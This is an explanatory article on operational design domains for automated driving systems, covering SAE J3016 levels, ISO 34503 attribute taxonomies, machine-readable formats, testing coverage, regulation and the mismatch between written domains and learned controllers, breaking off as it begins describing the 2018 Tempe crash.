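# Operational design domains: stating and checking the conditions under which a learned system can be relied on

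## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that the maker of an automated system declares it was designed for. The term comes from automated driving, and engineers now also use it for ships, trains and farm robots. The concept is based on the assumption that every automated system has limits, and that writing them down helps the people who build, buy or regulate the system.

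*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International and known in the industry as J3016, gives several examples of an operational design domain (ODD). One is for a feature that drives a car by itself in slow motorway traffic. The feature is designed for motorways, low speeds, fair weather and roads in good repair, with clear lane markings and no construction work. Together these conditions make up its ODD. If the traffic speeds up or a storm comes in, the car is outside the domain, even though nothing in it has broken. Another example is a vehicle that runs only inside one military base, by daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A third is a lorry that carries parts in the daytime from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route.

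### Who drives and who takes over

SAE International defines the dynamic driving task as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing a destination and a departure time. An automated driving system is hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis. Adaptive cruise control is not an automated driving system because it only keeps a car's distance from the one ahead.

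Eventually a system will fail or reach the edge of its domain and be unable to continue. The response is called the fallback. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop (on the hard shoulder, for example) that lowers the risk of a crash. The six levels of driving automation differ in who does which part of all this.

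| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | driver | driver | driver | not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | system does one, driver the other | driver | driver | limited |
| 2, partial automation | system | driver | driver | limited |
| 3, conditional automation | system | system | a user who stands ready | limited |
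| 4, high automation | system | system | system | limited |
| 5, full automation | system | system | system | unlimited |

For a passenger, the most important distinction is between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 user may stop watching the road but must respond when the system signals them to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. A Level 4 user has no such duty and may sleep. SAE defines these roles by the system's design and not by how people behave, so it still calls a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep the "fallback-ready user".

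The levels do not rank systems by quality or difficulty. How much of the work a system does is independent of where it can do it, and SAE International acknowledges that it combined the two in one scale for simplicity. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, because a shuttle on a fixed course behind physical barriers meets very little that its designers did not foresee. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A product's level is therefore not very informative without its domain. SAE asks for both and calls the pair a usage specification, such as "Level 3 in high-volume traffic on designated motorways" or "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centres".

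The level of automation also determines whether the feature or the driver is responsible for keeping its use within the ODD. By definition, Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor their ODD limits while running and prevent anyone from engaging them outside those limits. Level 1 and Level 2 features also have ODDs, but the driver decides whether conditions are suitable for switching them on. A driver who hasn't read the manual may not know that these features have limits.

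### From "driving mode" to ODD

The first edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), did not contain the term "operational design domain". It used "driving mode" for the circumstances in which a system operates. It dealt mainly with the upper three levels of automation, and it took most of its scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, adding full automation as a new level.

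A driving mode is a type of driving with its own demands, such as merging onto an expressway, cruising at high speed or crawling in a jam. The term describes what the vehicle is doing, so it is a poor fit for limits such as fog, nightfall or a city boundary, which are often the ones that matter. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2016) introduced the term operational design domain (ODD), defined as the specific conditions under which a system is designed to function, "including, but not limited to, driving modes". Its notes added geography, roadway, environment, traffic, speed and time as possible limits.

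The US Department of Transportation adopted J3016's six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of 2016. In the view of the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard. The ODD came with the levels, since the committee had already distinguished Level 4 from Level 5 by whether a system has a prescribed domain.

The committee revised the text again in June 2018 and, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in April 2021. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), SAE International's article on the joint release, lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 first among the changes. The 2021 text also advises against using "driving mode" to mean the ODD at all, on the grounds that the term is imprecise and "excludes many of the conditions that characterize an ODD".

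That is still the current wording. The ISO counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), remains in its first edition. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) examined how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016. They found a gap between the clarity the taxonomy offers and what these groups understand, and another between the topics it covers and the ones they need. Kim and colleagues want a revision, but concede that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is difficult.

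### The definition, word by word

The 2021 definition is a single sentence, and several ISO standards and a 2022 EU regulation on automated vehicles use nearly the same one. It opens with "operating conditions", meaning conditions around the vehicle, which SAE International distinguishes from the vehicle's own health. A radar that stops working is a system failure, while snow on the road may take the vehicle outside its domain. Either can trigger the fallback, and normal operation requires that neither has happened.

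The conditions belong to "a given driving automation system or feature thereof". One car may have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, each with its own domain, even if all four run on much the same hardware and software. A car therefore usually has no single ODD. The exception is a vehicle built to be driverless on every trip, where the feature and the vehicle are practically the same.

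The most important words in the definition are "specifically designed to function". The 2016 version referred instead to "specific conditions" for which a system is "designed", but both versions define the domain by what the manufacturer intended. The manufacturer determines a feature's domain, as it does the level. SAE International acknowledges that no complete set of tests could establish the level from outside, so the level reflects what the manufacturer meant to build. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it meets a road it cannot handle. Much the same is true of the domain. The definition sets no error rate, number of test miles or other threshold that a system must reach inside its ODD before the manufacturer may declare that domain.

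A system designed to "function" within its ODD may still need help with some situations there. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 vehicle encounters unannounced road construction within its ODD and cannot get past until a person at a remote site sends it a new path.

The rest of the sentence lists examples: environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the "requisite presence or absence" of certain traffic or road features. A domain may therefore require some features, such as lane markings, and exclude others, such as roadworks. SAE gives no full inventory of attributes, though other standards try to. A note adds that brief changes in conditions do not necessarily amount to an exit from the domain. For example, if a driving feature needs clearly visible lane lines and the paint fades for a short stretch, it may continue by using its map or the car in front, and ask the user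 to take over only if the lines stay faint for longer. Strictly, the written condition fails in both cases. SAE leaves it to the system to determine when the change is serious enough to act on, so the boundary of a domain is less sharp in practice than in its written definition.

People often speak of a feature's ODDs in the plural, one for weather, one for roads, one for speed. SAE International rejects this. A feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables go into it, because it operates as designed only when all of them meet their criteria at once. In symbols, if the current conditions are x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and Aᵢ is the set of acceptable values for the i-th variable, then

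D = {x : x₁ ∈ A₁ and x₂ ∈ A₂ and … and xₙ ∈ Aₙ}.

The conditions are joined by "and", so a situation must meet all of them to lie inside D. For the traffic-jam feature, a dry, well-marked motorway on which everyone is doing 120 kilometres per hour meets three of the four conditions, but it is outside D, just as a farm track in a blizzard is. Real domains can have less regular shapes than this formula allows, because the acceptable values of one variable may depend on another. For example, a maker might permit a lower top speed at night than by day, and the result would still be one domain.

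### What the limits do not reveal

The limits of an ODD generally reflect the system's technical capability, according to SAE International, but they may also come from the design of the vehicle. SAE adds in a footnote that they may reflect business considerations such as revenue potential and risk management. For example, a company may keep its driverless taxis out of a suburb because the cars cannot handle the roads there, or because too few people there would pay for a ride. The written ODD looks the same in both cases, so an outsider has to ask the company whether the cars could operate there.

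J3016 is also a voluntary vocabulary, "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and SAE warns against calling a feature unsafe or non-compliant because it does not fit the definition of some level. SAE expects makers to tell users about a feature's limitations, in an owner's manual for example, but sets no standard for how precisely they must do so. Binding requirements come from regulators who use J3016's terms.

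Even Level 5, which SAE defines as "unconditional", has limits. A Level 5 system must be able to drive anywhere on the roads of its region of the world, in any conditions in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive an ordinary car. White-out snow, flooded roads and glare ice may be too much for it, and in that case it pulls over and waits. Its limits are those of a typically skilled human driver, and nobody has written them out as a list of roads and weather.

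SAE also allows a system that can drive on every road in the United States to count as Level 5 if its maker confines it to that country for legal or commercial reasons. This fits awkwardly with the footnote on business reasons, because a commercial limit is part of the ODD for a Level 4 feature but apparently not for a Level 5 one. If a company's cars could drive wherever a human can, but the company offered them in only one city because only that city was profitable, one could argue for either level. The answer depends on facts about the system's ability that the written domain does not contain.

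### Written assumptions and learned ones

Suppose an engineer writes the rule by which a car keeps its distance from the one ahead. The code will include a figure for how hard the car can brake, probably one that suits dry tarmac. That figure is part of the controller's process model, which is what safety engineers call the picture of the road, the car and the traffic on which a controller acts. A colleague can find the figure in the code, notice that it applies only to dry roads, and either change the code or write "dry weather only" into the ODD.

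Automated driving now relies heavily on learned controllers, which interpret sensor data or choose actions using a function fitted to data rather than hand-written rules. A learned controller also has a process model, but it is implicit, spread over a very large number of fitted values. If most of its training images came from sunny places, the function may depend on sharp shadows or the colour of dry asphalt, and a colleague could not discover this by reading the code. The developers can still write "daylight, fair weather" into the ODD, and they may well be right. But that entry records what they had in mind and perhaps what they tested. SAE's definition does not require them to show that these conditions match the assumptions built into the fitted function.

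It is unclear what a written domain tells anyone about a system whose assumptions were learned. The domain of a traffic-jam feature can at least be described in terms of road, speed and weather. It is not obvious what the conditions would be for general-purpose AI, such as a large language model that people use for thousands of tasks its developer never listed.

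## How the conditions are written down

A driver can understand limits such as fair weather and clear lane markings, but an engineer building or testing J3016's traffic-jam feature needs to know how hard it may rain and how worn the paint may be. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, contains the main international taxonomy (a tree of attributes) for describing operating conditions, and rules for using it to write an ODD.

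The tree developed from *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), or PAS 1883, published by the UK's standards body, BSI. BSI (2020) called it the first taxonomy for the purpose when it was released. BSI withdrew it in March 2025, after the international version had superseded it. The replacement, BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), adds examples and explains the grammar.

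### The tree of attributes

ISO's taxonomy has three top-level classes of equal importance. Scenery elements are fixed in place, like roads and signs. They include traffic lights and drawbridges, which change state but not location. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are things that move, meaning other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

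Each class then branches. Scenery divides into zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, basic road structures and temporary structures. Drivable area has six branches, including lane specification, which covers lane dimensions, markings, type, direction of travel, speed limit and usage. Lane markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent, so a maker who wants to exclude roads with worn paint can do so five levels down.

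No such tree can be complete, so ISO lets users add attributes if they put them in the right branch, justify them and avoid conflicts with existing ones. Farm machines may need such additions. Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, argue that a domain for autonomous farm machines has to include soil, crop type and growth stage. They add a layer for the work, such as threshing or seeding, because it also limits the machine's speed and path.

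### What happens to an unlisted attribute

A written ODD can't mention everything, so it needs a rule for what it omits. ISO has two such rules for its tree of attributes. An ODD that names an attribute also covers everything beneath it, so listing "rainfall" without qualification includes cloudbursts as well as drizzle. If the system can handle only light rain, which ISO illustrates as less than 2.5 millimetres per hour, the maker has to specify that at the next level down. An ODD that names a zone, such as a port or a geofenced district, covers everything inside the zone except what it explicitly excludes.

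An ODD also needs a rule for attributes the writer leaves out. ASAM, the Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems, distinguishes a permissive mode, in which anything unlisted is inside the domain, from a restrictive mode, in which anything unlisted is outside it. A writer can set one mode for the whole domain or, as Felske and colleagues note, a different one for each attribute.

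If the writer forgets about fog in permissive mode, the maker accidentally declares that the car can drive in fog. ASAM gives a similar example with lane width, where the omission would commit an ordinary car to driving in lanes 1.5 metres wide. In restrictive mode, the same oversight puts the car outside its domain whenever fog appears, which is inconvenient but much safer. However, restrictive mode requires the writer to list every ordinary thing the car will meet. If motorcycles are missing from the list, the car will be outside its domain many times a day.

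### A motorway feature written out in full

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature, is an example of how makers describe their domains. In the summary by Shakeri (2024), of the German Aerospace Center, only two of its conditions have numbers: at least two lanes and speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour. The system also requires visible lane markings and no tunnels, and it asks the driver to take over in heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog, adverse traffic or at construction sites.

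The table below describes an invented feature of the same kind, in restrictive mode and in ISO's classes. The figures are illustrative, and a real manufacturer would have to justify each one.

| Class | Attribute | Permitted range | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | motorway with a barrier between directions | category |
| Scenery | Lanes in the direction of travel | 2 or more | lanes |
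| Scenery | Lane width | 3.0 to 4.0 | m |
| Scenery | Distance ahead at which the car detects both lane lines | 50 or more | m |
| Scenery | Distance to the next tunnel or roadworks | 1,000 or more | m |
| Environment | Rainfall, averaged over one minute | 0 to 2.5 | mm/h |
| Environment | Visibility | 200 or more | m |
| Environment | Illumination | 1,000 or more | lux |
| Dynamic | Own speed | 0 to 60 if dry, 0 to 40 if raining | km/h |
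| Dynamic | Other road users | cars, vans, lorries, buses, motorcycles | category |

Suppose a car is travelling at 45 kilometres per hour on a three-lane motorway on a drizzly afternoon. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the car detects both lane lines 60 metres ahead, and there are no tunnels or roadworks for several kilometres. Rain is falling at 1 millimetre per hour, visibility is 2 kilometres, illumination is 1,500 lux and the other vehicles are cars and lorries. These conditions satisfy nine rows of the table, but the speed limit in rain is 40 kilometres per hour, so the car is outside its domain until it slows to 40. If the drizzle turns to snow, the car is outside its domain at any speed, because the table does not list snowfall and the mode is restrictive.

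The speed row depends on the rainfall row. In an ISO example, a system may drive at up to 70 kilometres per hour in the dry and 40 in the rain. ISO requires makers to record such dependencies and lets them attach a duration to a limit, such as "up to two minutes of heavy rain". Stating a duration is one way to document the brief lapses in conditions that SAE International leaves to the system.

### Turning words into numbers

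"Light rain" is hard to define precisely. ISO sets the upper limit at 2.5 millimetres per hour, while a sample definition from ASAM puts heavy rain at more than 5 millimetres per hour with droplets over 1 millimetre across, so steady rain at 4 is neither light nor heavy. The averaging period also matters. If 2.5 millimetres fall in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 2.5 millimetres but the rate during the burst is 30 millimetres per hour, so a car that relied on the hourly average would treat a downpour as light rain.

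"Good lane markings" is harder to specify. ISO's categories (clear, blurred, temporary, none) are not measurements, and ISO requires whoever specifies an attribute to provide an objective measurement for it. Road engineers can measure how much light from headlights a painted line reflects back, but a car cannot easily do this while driving. The table instead uses the distance at which the car detects the lines, which the car can measure. This makes the limit depend on the car's own software and camera. A better camera would enlarge the domain without any change to the road, and a highway authority could not tell from the table which of its roads qualify. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) expects makers to describe their ODDs specifically enough for regulators and road operators as well as customers, and that row of the table would not meet this expectation.

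ISO leaves the choice of boundary "up to the manufacturers' discretion". Other parties can also write domains. For example, a city council might write one when it buys a driverless shuttle service, and the developer should then compare its own ODD with the council's before deployment. The taxonomy gives both sides the same row headings, but they still have to agree on the numbers. Two manufacturers who both write "light rain" may mean quite different things unless they also give a figure.

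### A format that software can read

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) points out that standards such as ISO 34503 typically rely on natural language and provide no standard way to exchange ODDs between tools. A test engineer who wants a simulator to generate only situations inside the domain has to translate the text by hand. ASAM OpenODD is meant to fill this gap. ASAM's project page describes ISO 34503 as structured natural language for human users and OpenODD as a format mainly for computers, though people should also be able to read it.

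ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of its ODD standard in April 2025, and this was still the current version in April 2026. It defines a general data model that can be expressed in several formats, including YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), spreadsheets and ASAM's own language for test scenarios. Tools can convert an ODD from one format to another. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported in 2026 that a Volkswagen engineer had described how MOIA America, the company's driverless-mobility affiliate, was implementing the standard.

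ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD treats an ODD as a database query that must return "in" or "out" for any fully described situation. To make the ODD machine-readable, the writer must give units for quantities, name the taxonomy and choose a mode, details that a human reader can do without. A yes-or-no answer is convenient for testing, but a NATO model of off-road mobility described by Felske and colleagues instead estimates the probability that a vehicle will get across a given piece of terrain.

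Skoglund and colleagues instead wrote part of the ISO tree in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template accepts lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 and speed limits up to 30. When they entered a speed limit of 31, the software reported the line at fault and did not produce the ODD. The published code gives no unit for the 30. Thirty kilometres per hour is a residential speed limit, but 30 metres per second is 108 kilometres per hour, a motorway speed. The software checks whether a number is within the range, but not whether the range suits the car. Skoglund and colleagues describe translating the taxonomy into code as delicate, and warn that their version may contain errors or gaps.

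Once a car's software can read the ODD, the car could in principle check its surroundings against it while driving. ISO 34503 excludes monitoring requirements from its scope, but it does require makers to define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still inside the ODD. It also requires the system or a human dispatcher to be able to compare current conditions with the ODD, but it sets no figure for how accurate the comparison must be, how often it must happen or how much warning it must give. The draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), stated that the system "shall perceive" its environment, and "shall" marks a requirement in ISO's usage. The published version has "will perceive" instead.

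### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a tester picks four values for each of the ten rows in the table, such as 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 millimetres per hour for rainfall. That gives

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

At ten minutes per drive, one car would need about 20 years of non-stop driving to test every combination of the ten attributes once, and an eleventh attribute would raise that to 80 years. ISO distinguishes the domain from a scenario, which adds the behaviour of other road users. For example, a lorry can cut in at many different distances and speeds on the same road in the same rain.

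Exhaustive testing is therefore infeasible, and the developer must argue that the tests they ran represent the rest. One option is to test every pair of conditions at least once. Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 combinations. A single drive covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen drives can cover them all. This is good evidence if failures come from one or two conditions at a time, but it may miss a failure that needs three, such as low sun on a wet road with worn markings.

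In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Frank Fratrik of the company Edge Case Research warned that some combinations of factors may be dangerous even if developers have dealt with each factor individually. They called for ways to manage the number of combinations without missing the dangerous ones.

A developer can also leave out situations that hardly ever happen, which Skoglund and colleagues describe as cutting off the long tail once the chance of a serious omission is low enough. Koopman and Fratrik object that "unlikely" events happen frequently across a large fleet. For example, if a situation arises once in ten million kilometres, a fleet that covers a million kilometres a day will meet it about every ten days. They accept that a developer may exclude a rare combination of conditions, but only with a rigorous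 justification of how improbable it is.

ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage, but does not specify how much coverage is enough. Researchers have started to work on coverage measures. *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2023) discusses metrics for ODDs alone and for ODDs together with collections of test scenarios. A coverage percentage still depends on which attributes the taxonomy includes, because a condition that nobody listed does not count as untested.

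### What weather and roads leave out

Koopman and Fratrik listed such conditions from their work on autonomous vehicle projects. They found the usual descriptions of a domain, by road type, geography, speed and weather, "somewhat simplistic". Their list includes physical factors such as road slope, glare and electromagnetic interference, but much of it is about people and places.

The conditions can include local customs. Drivers negotiate through gestures and the way they move their cars, and conventions differ by region. Some places have blue stop signs or horizontal traffic lights. In some cities, residents reserve a parking space by putting a chair in it. Camera images would show only an ordinary chair, so a driving system would need information about the custom to recognize that the space is reserved.

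Besides cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the list of road users includes funeral processions, parades, street festivals, farm equipment, draft animals, flocks and herds, delivery robots and protected wildlife. Some people, such as small children, cannot follow the rules, and others may attack the vehicle or try to hijack it. A taxonomy may cover all of these people with one entry for "pedestrian", but a child who runs into the road and a police officer directing traffic require very different responses.

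Infrastructure also fails or changes. Bridges wash out, power lines come down, maps go out of date, and a hurricane evacuation may bring temporary traffic rules. The ISO tree covers some of this with branches for temporary structures, mobile work zones and connectivity. Users can add other conditions, but only ones they think of, and such lists are published to help them do that.

Koopman and Fratrik treat the ODD as only one of four dimensions that a developer has to cover. The others are the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it may suffer. In their view, the developer must either show that the vehicle handles each combination across the four or declare that combination outside the intended operation. There are far more of these than the million combinations in the motorway example. A narrow ODD helps because it removes many items from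 all four lists. Koopman and Fratrik also expect their own list to be incomplete, and think that handling every item on it correctly would not prove a vehicle safe.

### Where the law requires a written domain

ISO 34503 and OpenODD are voluntary, but some laws require a maker to declare an ODD to get a vehicle approved. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, the legal category for Level 3 motorway features such as Drive Pilot. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 from January 2023. The regulation restricts these systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Within these limits, the manufacturer specifies the weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions for which it designed the system.

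EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, covers fully automated vehicles such as driverless shuttles in a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed hubs, and automated valet parking. It requires the manufacturer to set the ODD's conditions and boundaries as measurable limits, so "light rain" alone would not be enough, but the manufacturer chooses the numbers. The system must also recognise when those conditions are met and anticipate leaving the ODD. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, time of day and lane markings. ISO's standard does not include this duty to monitor.

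The UN has also been preparing rules for automated driving systems of all kinds, without Regulation 157's restriction to motorways. Its forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, planned to vote in June 2026 on two texts, one for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both rely on a safety case from the manufacturer that includes a description of the ODD. The first would take at least six months to enter into force after a vote, so even if adopted on schedule it would not bind anyone before about January 2027.

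## The written domain, the world and what the system can do

A manufacturer can state every limit in measurable units, in a machine-readable format, and still be wrong about its own vehicle. Separating three sets of conditions helps show how.

The written domain, D, is the ODD, the set of conditions the maker declares. The operational domain, O, contains the conditions the system meets or could meet in service, including those it wasn't designed for. The validity envelope, V, contains the conditions under which the system performs as required. The maker can change D by editing a document. It has some influence over O, because it chooses where to sell or run the vehicle, but it can't control the weather or other drivers. V depends on the hardware and software, and the maker can only estimate it, mostly by testing.

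V also depends on how good the performance has to be. If p(x) is the rate of serious failures in conditions x, and ε is the highest rate that the maker or a regulator will accept, then

V = {x : p(x) ≤ ε}.

A stricter ε shrinks V even if the vehicle doesn't change. An ODD doesn't include an ε, so two makers who declare the same ODD may have very different failure rates in mind.

### Where the sets overlap

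For the motorway traffic-jam feature, a slow queue on a dry, well-marked road is inside all three sets if the feature stays in its lane and keeps its distance there.

Snowstorm conditions are in O but outside both D and V. The written limit is useful here because a Level 3 feature should refuse to start or ask the driver to take over.

Some conditions are in O and V but outside D, so the system would work in them although its maker does not claim that it would. For example, a maker that set a limit of 60 kilometres per hour because the law then allowed no more may have built a car that drives well at 70. The harm in such cases is mostly lost convenience. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a more worrying hypothetical case, in which a vehicle has left its ODD without detecting it and still drives normally, but could no longer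 bring itself to a safe stop. If a fault then occurs, the outcome may be "a matter of luck". Whether this vehicle is inside V depends on whether the required performance includes the fallback, and for a driverless vehicle it surely should.

Conditions can also be in D but outside O. A robotaxi company might include snow in its ODD but run its cars only in Phoenix. If the cars can't handle snow, that mistake does no harm until the company expands to a snowy city such as Minneapolis.

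The dangerous conditions are in D and O but outside V. Suppose sealed cracks in the asphalt shine after light rain, and the traffic-jam feature sometimes mistakes them for lane lines. The light rain, clear lane markings and low speed satisfy every line of the ODD, so nothing in the ODD triggers a handover, and the driver may be reading a newspaper, as the maker allows. A domain monitor (a runtime check on whether the current conditions satisfy the written domain) would correctly report that the car is inside its ODD.

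To rule this out, the maker needs D ∩ O ⊆ V, meaning that the system performs as required in every declared condition it can encounter. To achieve this, the maker can declare fewer conditions, deploy in fewer places or improve the system. All three require some knowledge of where V ends.

### A formal version with two sets

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) defines the operational domain as the attributes of the physical surroundings in which vehicles travel, including terrain, infrastructure, weather and traffic. The ODD is the subset of this domain in which a specific system "is specifically designed and engineered to operate safely". Shakeri calls the statements that mark out this subset the ODD specification. The ODD may contain infinitely many combinations of conditions, while its specification has to be a finite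 text, though people often treat the two as the same thing.

Each attribute has a set of possible values. In Shakeri's example, the road type can be motorway, regional or rural, and a pedestrian is either present or absent. With only these two attributes, the operational domain has 3 × 2 = 6 elements. In general, it is the product of all the value sets,

OD = 𝒟₁ × 𝒟₂ × … × 𝒟ₙ.

At any time and place, each attribute has one value, and the list of these values is one element of OD. The specification joins its statements with "and", like the formula for D in the first section. Shakeri's example has three statements: the road type is motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 kilometres per hour. Monitoring the ODD means checking these statements against the current conditions around the vehicle. The example also shows how easily a translation into symbols goes wrong, because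 its wording allows speeds "up to" 60 but its formula excludes a car doing exactly 60.

Shakeri argues from these definitions that a general "ODD taxonomy" makes no sense, because an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its designers change the sensors or the software. In Shakeri's view, ISO 34503 and its British predecessor, PAS 1883, describe the attributes of the operational domain but call the result an ODD taxonomy. Shakeri also objects that SAE's definition never relates the ODD to the operational domain, and that researchers have therefore invented vague extra terms. The confusion may also have affected testing. Shakeri knew of no method that generated test scenarios from the operational domain, only methods that started from an ODD, and scenarios drawn only from inside a car's ODD do not test what it does outside.

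The criticism of the name seems right, and ISO's text supports it. The 2022 draft of ISO 34503 had "Taxonomy for operational design domain" in its title. The published version has "Specification" instead, but still contains a chapter called "ODD taxonomy". A city council that writes an ODD to buy a shuttle service, as ISO allows, has no system whose design it could describe, so it describes its streets instead. However, the published standard defines the operational domain separately.

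Shakeri's definition in words requires that designers built the system to operate "safely", but the formula admits any conditions that satisfy the specification. If a maker mistakenly allows dense fog, the formal ODD includes it, however badly the car drives in it. Because the formalism has no symbol for V, it can represent a car leaving its written limits but not an error in the limits themselves.

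### Target and current operational domains

Two similar ISO terms add to the confusion. The target operational domain is the conditions in which people will expect a system to operate, and the current operational domain is the conditions around the vehicle at present. ISO also uses "operational domain" on its own, more broadly than O, for any set of operating conditions, including synthetic ones for a simulator.

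| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | what the maker designed this shuttle for | up to 25 km/h, no snow |
| Target operational domain | the place where it will run | a campus with snow on ten days a year |
| Current operational domain | conditions around it now | 15 km/h, snow beginning to fall |

FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, lists the current and target operational domains as known synonyms for the ODD. But another entry, FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), says that the target domain may include conditions outside the ODD, which would be impossible if the terms were synonyms. Treating the current domain as a synonym is worse, because a vehicle could then never leave its ODD, since whatever surrounded it would be its ODD.

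ISO is not entirely consistent either. In one passage it expects the target domain often to be larger than the ODD, in another it expects the ODD to be larger, and in a third it allows both. The passages make more sense if the target domain has two uses. It can describe the campus, in which case it includes the ten days of snow whether or not any shuttle can handle them, or it can be a requirement in a tender, which rules out any shuttle whose ODD does not cover those days. If the university buys such a shuttle anyway, ISO expects measures to reduce the risk, and the simplest would be to keep the shuttle in its garage when it snows.

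### "Designed to function" and "can perform"

ISO 34503 takes its definition of the ODD from the joint ISO and SAE taxonomy, which uses the words "specifically designed to function". But its introduction describes the ODD as the conditions in which an automated driving system "can perform the dynamic driving task (DDT) safely during a trip", and a later clause uses the phrase "designed to operate safely". The "can perform" wording probably came from BSI, which used nearly the same words to present PAS 1883 in 2020.

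In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) quote the sentence from the introduction as ISO's definition and infer that the ODD marks the boundaries within which the system will function correctly.

This matters after a crash. Suppose a car on a dry motorway hits a stationary van, and every condition was within the limits in the car's manual. If the ODD is what the maker designed the car for, the car failed inside its ODD and the maker has a defect to explain. If the ODD is where the car can drive safely, the maker could reply that this stretch of road must have been outside the ODD, since the car could not drive safely there. D would then be a subset of V by definition, so the dangerous region would be empty even after a crash like this one. A driver also couldn't look up the ODD in advance, because the manual would contain only the maker's estimate of it.

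People have good reason to prefer the "can perform" wording. Buyers, regulators and road authorities want to know what the vehicle can do, and ISO wants makers to use the ODD to communicate capabilities and limitations. A list of conditions without a performance claim would be of little use to them. But the maker can make that claim separately by stating that the system meets a given standard throughout its ODD. A tester who finds a failure then refutes the claim without changing what the ODD means.

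### The argument that networks have domains of their own

For a learned component, it may be hard to make such a claim about conditions described in words. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue against putting most of the effort into the written domain.

1. Engineers describe a system's operating environment in human concepts, such as road layouts, signs, weather and types of road user.
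2. This works for conventional machinery. Engineers can build parts for a stated range, simple sensors can check the range, and a human operator understands the environment much as the designers do.
3. A machine-learning component, such as a neural network, has no such understanding. It works on arrays of numbers.
4. The conditions in which the network works therefore need not match any description in human concepts.
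5. So developers who rely too heavily on a human-written domain to plan their tests will miss safety problems and gain false confidence.

The fourth step is plausible because a network that detects objects computes its labels from pixel values, none of which represents fog directly. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million of these values. Fog may change them in a way that hardly affects the result, while something that no driver would notice may affect it a great deal. Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, are equally hard for a network.

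In one example, YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled a piece of street art on a building as a bus. A person would not make this mistake, and an ODD based on roads, weather and traffic would probably not exclude streets with murals.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives a further reason to expect a mismatch. Engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the operational domain, because the model can learn from examples instead. They probably cannot write a complete domain for the finished system either.

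Ryan and McDermid think a tighter ODD, more edge cases or more training data would only "plug a few more holes" without solving the problem. They propose that developers use the human-written domain to design the network, then probe the trained network to find out where it works. Developers would look for ways to manage the gaps elsewhere in the system, and would retrain only if a gap were serious and they had no better remedy. Retraining can move the network's boundaries, so the safety analysis might have to start again. Ryan and McDermid do not describe a method for probing the network, and say they are unsure how feasible one would be.

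### The Tempe crash

Ryan and McDermid's other example is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Volvo test vehicle operated by Uber hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An automated driving system was in control, with a human operator in the driving seat.

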